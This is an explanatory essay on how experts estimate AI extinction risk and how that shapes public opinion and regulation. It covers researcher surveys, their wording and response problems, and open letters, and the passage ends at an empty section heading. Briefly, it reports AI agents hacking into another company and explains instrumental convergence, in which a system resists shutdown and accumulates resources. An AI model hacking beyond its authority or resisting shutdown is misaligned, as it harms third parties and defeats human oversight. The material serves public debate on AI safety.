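# Expert agreement on AI extinction risk, public opinion and the regulation of AI

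## The question and its parts

AI extinction risk is the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. Many AI researchers think this probability is too high to ignore, but they disagree enormously about its size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, lists personal estimates of the probability of extinction or something close to it, ranging from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety). Expert opinion is one of the few things lawmakers can use to decide what to require of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because they have to decide long before anyone can show which estimate is right.

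Scientists had warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, most visibly in a one-sentence statement in 2023, but the issue became urgent for legislators in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The warnings sounded plausible because, over the summer, some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside Anthropic's rival OpenAI had hacked into another company.

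Members of Congress reacted within days. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Federal policy changed less. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reported in November that President Trump had chosen a voluntary partnership over an industry-wide mandate. Under the partnership, developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release.

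### A causal question and a normative one

Do experts' beliefs change the law, and do they do so by changing public opinion? This is a causal question, and experiments, polls and the record of legislation provide evidence about it. Whether expert agreement *should* determine what AI law requires and whom it covers is a normative question, which no poll can answer. Scientists' influence on a legislature may not match their expertise, since it might follow them on points where they have no special insight or ignore them where they do.

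The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give very different answers to the two questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that estimates of AI doom now drive public debate and policy attention to an unprecedented degree, which they think is a mistake. One reason is that no validated model or method supports the estimates. They also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

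Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers at the research project AI Impacts, answers objections of this kind in the project's *FAQ*. She argues that every policy on a new technology already relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She adds that the forecasts are rough and better suited to prompting closer analysis than to direct use. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since neither wants a legislature to act on an exact percentage. They still disagree about how much justification a rule needs when it binds people who do not share the worry.

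### Two routes from experts to the law

Experts can influence lawmakers through the public. Researchers issue a warning, voters hear it and grow concerned, and politicians respond to the voters. Social scientists call this mediation, meaning that one thing affects another through a third. It works only if expert warnings change public opinion and public opinion changes what lawmakers do.

Experts can also reach officials directly, by testifying at a hearing, briefing a minister's staff or sending an open letter that a senator reads. A handful of trusted advisers may count for more than a national campaign if most influence takes this direct route. But if most influence passes through the public, it matters a great deal what ordinary people think experts believe, and whether they care enough to vote on it.

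The routes are hard to tell apart from the outside, as September 2026 illustrates. Anthropic's researchers gave their warnings in the second week of the month, and members of Congress had responded by the 11th. On the 16th, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. This order fits the direct route somewhat better, since the politicians spoke before the poll appeared, but it is weak evidence. Politicians guess at public opinion without waiting for polls, and the summer's hacking incident may have alarmed researchers, voters and legislators at the same time, so none of them need have influenced the others.

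Senator Bernie Sanders used both routes in one speech that December. According to the text printed in NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'*, he told colleagues that 81% of Americans believe Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI, pointed to the recent midterm elections, and cited experts' fears. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari had based her call for a pause on the warnings of engineers and scientists, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Such appeals show which arguments politicians expect to persuade others. It is usually harder to find out what persuaded the politicians themselves.

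### What "extinction risk" covers

Strictly speaking, extinction risk is the risk that every human being dies, but the best-known figures also cover other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gives three versions of the question. In each, respondents estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is future AI advances in the first version, human inability to control advanced AI in the second, and future AI advances within 100 years in the third.

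A researcher who answers this question counts futures in which humans go extinct, and may also count futures in which people live on, even comfortably, under machines they can never again overrule. The chance that at least one of two things happens is at least as high as the chance of either alone, so the answer is an upper limit on the probability that the researcher gives to extinction itself. It does not show how far below that limit the probability lies.

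People tend to drop the second half of the phrase when they repeat the results. AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, with a median answer of 10% to the general question, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, warned readers that the figure does not stand for extinction alone. But in November Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligent AI built with present methods would go catastrophically wrong, told TVW that the median view was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Headlines can make the same mistake. Chivers (2026) is titled *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but it quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive.

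Extinction and permanent disempowerment need different arguments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not by itself kill everyone. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any single disaster, if people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, lose their ability to act for themselves, and never regain it. Evidence for one outcome may have little bearing on the other, and a law that guards against engineered pathogens would not stop a slow transfer of authority to AI systems.

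It is not obvious that human extinction and disempowerment are equally bad. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked with some exasperation what could be similarly bad to everyone dying. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an analysis of how AI systems might take power from humans, treats the claim that disempowerment would be bad as a premise that a reader may question. Anyone optimistic about the future those AI systems would create will think disempowerment a smaller loss. Two researchers can therefore agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the predicted world belongs in the same category as extinction.

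"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated risks over three rounds, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. A million deaths is roughly one in eight thousand of the world's population, and a financial crash could pass the monetary threshold without killing anyone. Experts could therefore agree strongly about catastrophe in this sense and still hold any view about extinction.

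### Three things experts might agree on

Consensus here means agreement among nearly all relevant experts on a stated claim, so a majority alone is not enough. The claim has to be stated because "experts agree about AI risk" could refer to at least three things: that the risk of extinction is not negligible, how large it is, or what governments should do about it.

Suppose that three AI researchers, Anna, Ben and Chloe, agree in a signed letter that AI poses a real risk of human extinction. Anna and Ben each put the chance at 2%, and Chloe puts it at 40%. Anna wants governments to halt frontier development, because she thinks no company should be allowed to take a 2% chance of killing everyone. Ben wants only published safety tests, because he expects AI to save many lives and thinks a halt would drive the work abroad. Chloe also opposes a halt, because she believes no government could enforce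 it, and wants public money for safety research. A lawmaker who reads the letter can't tell how likely the signers think extinction is or which policies they want. Agreement on the probability wouldn't settle the policy either, since Anna and Ben give the same estimate and still disagree about a halt.

Real respondents hold similar combinations of views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both items, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention even if people exaggerate it. Field also found little consensus on when to build artificial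 general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The small sample and 10% response rate are reasons to distrust the exact shares, but even a small sample can show that some people hold both views.

Confusing the claims can also make agreement look weaker than it is. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were 1%, 10% and 25%, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. The spread does show deep disagreement about the size of the risk. But a 25th percentile of 1% means that about three-quarters of respondents, a large majority though not a consensus, gave at least a 1% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Most people would call a 1% chance of that more than negligible.

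Experts also talk past each other most often about the size of the risk. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from the same autumn. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. No one can rank or average these estimates, because their time limits and conditions differ. Williams's condition matters especially for policy. Another researcher might give a low figure because he expects governments to intervene, and a government that took that figure as a reason not to would remove the basis for the estimate.

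### What a rule requires and whom it covers

People who agree on "what to do" can still disagree about the content and scope of regulation. The content is what a rule requires, for example that a company publish its safety test results before it releases a model. The scope is which developers, systems and activities the rule covers. The same duty to publish could apply only to companies that train frontier models, or also to a hospital that uses a small AI program to sort appointment letters.

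Sanders plans to reintroduce a bill that would treat two groups of AI systems differently, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. It would ban the development of superintelligent systems, meaning those able to surpass human abilities, and pause work on other advanced AI until safety regulations exist. Experts could support both measures and still disagree about which systems count as "advanced", and for most companies that definition would determine whether the law applied to them.

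### Who counts as an expert

An expert is someone whose training or work bears on the claim at issue. This definition is harder to apply to AI extinction risk than to most technologies, because nobody has yet built or studied the systems in question and the argument for extinction draws on several fields. Machine-learning engineers know how developers train a model, but biologists are better placed to judge whether some humans would survive an engineered epidemic, and scholars of law and policy to judge whether a licensing scheme would work.

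Even within computing, people disagree about which expertise is relevant. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) argues that most AI researchers are not AI safety researchers, much as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Field found some evidence that knowledge is unevenly spread. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about the mathematics of current machine learning.

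Forecasters have a different kind of competence, a record of accurate predictions across many subjects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its respondents have no known forecasting skill, but ranks them among the people best placed to make educated guesses. Forecasters' records are also an imperfect guide to how well they can predict extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters by setting a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that this method is not fully satisfactory when the prediction is the death of all humans. Tetlock and others now also collect forecasts of smaller AI disasters, which would leave people alive to check the predictions.

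The answer depends on which group is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while forecasters with outstanding records put it at 1%, as the economist Ezra Karger describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. There is no neutral way to choose the group. People who enter AI safety research often do so because they already fear the outcome, while people who build AI have careers and sometimes fortunes that depend on its continued development.

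## What surveys of AI researchers find

The best-known figures on AI extinction risk come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016, using almost identical questions. Since 2022, its main question has covered extinction and severe disempowerment together, in the general version and the two narrower ones described above. The first survey had only a looser question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that respondents divided their probability among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, with human extinction given as the example for the worst outcome.

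| Wave | Respondents analysed | Median probability | Even odds of human-level machines by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The last column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

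The mean answer is much higher than the median, or middle answer, because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. In 2023 the 1,321 people who received the general question gave a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was 5%. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same mean and median. The mean is therefore a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes.

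AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave, from December 2024. Portfolio reports that the mean answer to the general question was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%.

The median doubled in a year, but opinion moved less than that suggests. People who estimate probabilities favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Because that share was close to half, a few more answers of 10% were enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points. Respondents answered well over a year before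 the hacking incident and public warnings of 2026, so those events can't explain the rise, and the survey can't show how they changed researchers' minds.

Some optimists also give high estimates of the danger. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Most respondents were very unsure how things would turn out, and someone that unsure can expect AI to do a great deal of good while still thinking it might end in disaster.

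### How far the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts has long known that small changes in a question can produce large changes in the answers. In the 2024 wave, it asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked another the same about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The first group's answers gave even odds by 2042 and the second group's by 2098, a 56-year gap that AI Impacts cannot fully explain. Answers also differed in 2023, when respondents who named a year for a given probability gave even odds of human-level machines within 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year gave even odds within 34 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for predicting advanced AI, lists such framing effects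 among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

The extinction questions have given steadier results. Every version in every wave up to 2023 had a median of 5% or 10%. In 2023, however, the version about humans losing control of advanced AI had a median of 10%, while the general version about AI advances had a median of 5%. This is inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI advances and so cannot be more likely than the general case. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one version at random, so the medians can conflict without any respondent contradicting themselves. But people seem to find a disaster more probable when the question specifies how it would happen.

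A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect. They showed one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the ordinary question. If AI researchers react in the same way, a stated 5% might stand for a tiny probability. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher answers, even though they have had time to notice how small probabilities can be. This is a good reply to the suggestion that respondents misreport a number they have in mind, but it is less convincing if many of them have no number in mind and make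 one up to suit the question.

Other critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of its questions approached AI from the standpoint of existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves them no room to describe the risk in their own terms.

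AI Impacts answers that it tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they read them, and that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. It adds that every respondent who finished the survey gave a probability for something like extinction twice, under different wordings, and that the four wordings led to similar medians. This makes it unlikely that one badly chosen phrase produced the result. But all four wordings mention human extinction and require a number, so the answers do not show what researchers would have said unprompted.

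### Who answered and who did not

Most researchers AI Impacts contacts do not reply. For the 2024 wave, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Without some assumption about the 90% who did not reply, the survey shows only that between about 5% and 95% of the researchers invited would give a probability of at least 10%. Suppose that AI Impacts had invited 1,000 researchers and that 100 had replied, 51 of whom gave a probability that high. The share among all those invited would be about 5% (51 in 1,000) if none of the other 900 shared that view, and about 95% (951 in 1,000) if all of them did.

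For the true share to be a quarter instead of a half, only about 22% of the researchers who didn't reply could hold the view, compared with 51% of those who did. A gap that large is possible if worried researchers are much more willing to answer.

AI Impacts has several reasons to doubt that respondents were unusually worried about extinction. Most come from the 2023 survey, in which 15% of those invited took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the $50 payment gave people with no interest in extinction a reason to answer. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone left when extinction came up. Even if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried, including them would have left the median at 5%, because the answer at the 47.5th percentile was also 5%. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were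 less likely than average to respond and gave higher probabilities, so their underrepresentation would have made the published figure too low.

Committed safety researchers can't be responsible for the headline result, even if they are more likely to take part. The strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They had no special reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about the future of AI, and their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of the whole sample described the subject as a particular interest.

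But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the median reflects many first impressions. In an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader raised a similar concern, doubting that so broad a group could all be experts. Another replied that the paper used the word to mean experts in machine learning and never claimed that respondents knew much about risk. AI Impacts has a fairly good case that it measured respondents' judgements correctly, but how far those judgements deserve trust is a separate question.

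Open recruitment can distort results much more. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and AI progress since 2023.

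Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents the people who build the most capable systems, because frontier AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to choose whom to invite. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the survey's risk estimates. Employees of these companies have given some of the highest public estimates, but much of the enthusiasm for building the technology quickly also comes from them.

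### What researchers name as their greatest worry

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) wrote to 99,516 researchers who had recently published papers in AI and related fields. Their survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories.

Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). The team concludes that researchers mostly regard AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "normal technology", and think its main dangers come from the way people use it.

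The figure of 3.4% is a little too low to compare with the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), disempowerment (1.0%), and superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), as well as unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Some of these answers describe outcomes that the AI Impacts question would include. All five categories add up to 12%, which is still a small minority, and the true share must be lower because one answer could belong to as many as three categories.

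This result and the AI Impacts survey, in which half of the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, can both be true, because a researcher can see that much risk and still worry more about something else. For example, a researcher named Maria might see a 10% chance that AI will lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment at some point, and be almost certain that fake videos will disrupt the next election in her country. If asked what worries her most, she may well write "fake videos", because they are close at hand and she expects to see the damage herself. If every AI researcher gave the same answers as Maria, AI Impacts would find a median of 10% and the UCL team would find nobody who named extinction.

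AI Impacts' own data suggest that many researchers do resemble Maria. Its 2024 wave also asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. The sample thus ranked several more familiar harms higher, though its median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

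The UCL result is evidence against the idea that researchers think about extinction most of the time. It does not show that the other 96% consider extinction impossible or not worth guarding against, because respondents could name only one worry. The conclusion about "normal technology" goes further than that question can support, and another answer in the same survey is evidence against it. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only 5% of them did, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

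Non-response is at least as serious a problem here. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. It analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people it invited, and offered no payment for taking part. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field.

A lawmaker could reasonably use one survey's probabilities to help judge whether researchers think extinction is likely enough to justify precautions, and the other's list of worries to see which harms researchers would prioritize.

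### Safety specialists, forecasters and two pictures of AI

AI safety specialists give much higher probabilities than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, ahead of a summit on existential security, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 and agreed to share their answers. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. They know the arguments better than most machine-learning researchers, but the group is tiny, and someone who thought the danger negligible would have had little reason to attend. AI Impacts found that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give only similar or somewhat higher answers than others, so reflection alone may not explain the difference, and self-selection into the field probably plays a part.

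Interviews with people inside AI companies have the same weakness. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that number absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample. The interviews are good evidence that some well-placed insiders are very worried, but they cannot show how many are.

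The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and people with good forecasting records about measurable outcomes. In late spring 2026 it asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of an article by that news agency. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, though it calls the odds disturbingly high. The institute's definition is broader than extinction, since a disaster that killed 10% of the world's population, more than 800 million people, would leave over seven billion alive. It is also narrower than the AI Impacts question in one respect, because it excludes a future in which AI systems take permanent control without killing anyone. Estimates for the two questions therefore can't be converted into each other.

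The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also shows how much forecasts depend on the assumed speed of AI progress. Experts saw roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Some of the disagreement about extinction may also come from this, since respondents to a general question each make their own assumption about how fast AI will develop.

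Field's survey of 111 experts suggests a deeper reason for the disagreement. The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that may escape control. The second group considered AI safety much more important.

Whether experts think of AI as an agent or a tool affects which arguments they can take seriously. One example is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with different goals will share some sub-goals. An advanced system whose only aim is to raise a warehouse's profits could not do so once someone had switched it off, and it could do more with extra money and computing power. It would therefore have a reason to prevent its own shutdown and gather resources, although nobody gave it either aim. A system built to discover medicines would have the same reasons. This argument will worry someone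 who thinks of AI as an agent, but it will hardly persuade someone who thinks of AI as a tool, because a tool has no aims to protect.

Field writes in his summary that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that 63% had at most heard of it, which implies that the other 37% knew it better. On either figure, most of the sample knew little or nothing about one of the main arguments for extinction risk. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field infers that safety researchers should begin by explaining them. He may be right, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who find the idea far-fetched are unlikely to read about it. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could do so by teaching the argument to some experts chosen at random and comparing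 their later estimates with everyone else's.

### Where researchers agree and where they divide

Researchers agree most on questions that have little to do with extinction. In the UCL survey, fewer than 1% agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, and almost all thought that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

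Most researchers in recent surveys also want more work on safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research. The survey that found 68% described safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could support that work to reduce software failures in hospitals without thinking about extinction, so these results don't show why researchers want more of it.

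Many researchers also think that developers and governments should be responsible for the consequences of AI. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States also found a desire for more regulation.

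Researchers disagree sharply about how fast AI should develop. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked them which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but slowing down did not have majority support.

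Researchers' opinions may have since moved towards caution. In an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

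This is weak evidence of a change. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the poll was open to anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. Cybernews also ran the poll within weeks of the resignation and warnings at Anthropic, when worried researchers may have been especially willing to reply. Finally, AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI in general, while Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. A researcher could want ordinary AI to spread faster and the most advanced systems to develop more slowly, and so give both answers without having changed her mind.

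## Joint statements and testimony: how experts reach governments directly

A joint statement is a short text, such as an open letter, that many experts sign. Its influence on a government depends on who signs it, and experts generally sign only what they agree with. Suppose that 1,000 researchers think AI could cause human extinction, and that 150 of them also want a pause in development. A letter that only described the danger could collect 1,000 signatures, but adding a call for a pause would reduce the maximum to 150. The longer list would be more impressive, but lawmakers would learn less from that letter about what to do.

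Unlike a joint statement, testimony comes from one expert speaking only for herself, so she can give a probability, criticise a particular bill and answer questions. But she can't show that her colleagues agree with her, and she speaks because a legislator chose to invite her.

### Five texts and what they asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the first of these texts to reach a wide public, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. It did not say what the safety rules drawn up during the pause should contain, or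 what should happen if none existed after six months.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that, before it improved its checks, people had maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. It also said that not all the real signers agreed with the letter completely.

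Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no measure or institution to carry one out, so a minister could cite it in support of either a small research grant or a total ban.

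The three chief executives had not signed the March pause letter, which called on their own companies to stop work. The difference in wording probably explains much of why they signed the May sentence, which made no demands of them.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute demanded much more in a 30-word statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the first signers, along with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bloomberg Government's headline named Prince Harry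 before Hinton (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Many of the best-known signers had no expertise in AI, so the list is better evidence of broad political support than of expert agreement.

By August 2026 this statement, which called for a ban, had 134,015 signatures, while the letter calling for a six-month pause had 31,810. Members of the public could sign both texts, so the totals mostly measure how many people heard of them and cared enough to respond. The trade-off between stronger demands and more signatures applies within a fixed group, such as senior researchers or company executives.

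An ambiguous statement can also attract signers who disagree with each other. Russell said in the institute's press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are possible because the text leaves out who would decide that scientists had reached consensus, how many of them would have to agree, and who would enforce the prohibition until then.

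Employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as one for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter did not specify what the tools should be, who should decide to use them, or what evidence would justify that decision.

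The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how widely supporters of this wording disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

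Such comments show that some signers disagreed, but not how many. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day. It has 1,134 signers, only 70 of whom left a comment. Almost a quarter of the signers (267) are anonymous, so an outsider can't judge their expertise.

The signers were also a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count in which they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research. As with the surveys of AI researchers, silence is hard to interpret, since the other 96% or so across the three companies may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never opened the email. The signers' seniority is better evidence. They included Anthropic's chief executive,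 Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to this year's security failures or to machines that replace humanity. He argued that a reader might think of the first, while many signers meant the second. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it brought in more people. A vaguer letter reaches more offices in Congress, but the people who read it there may not learn what its authors fear.

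### A longer text with softer verbs

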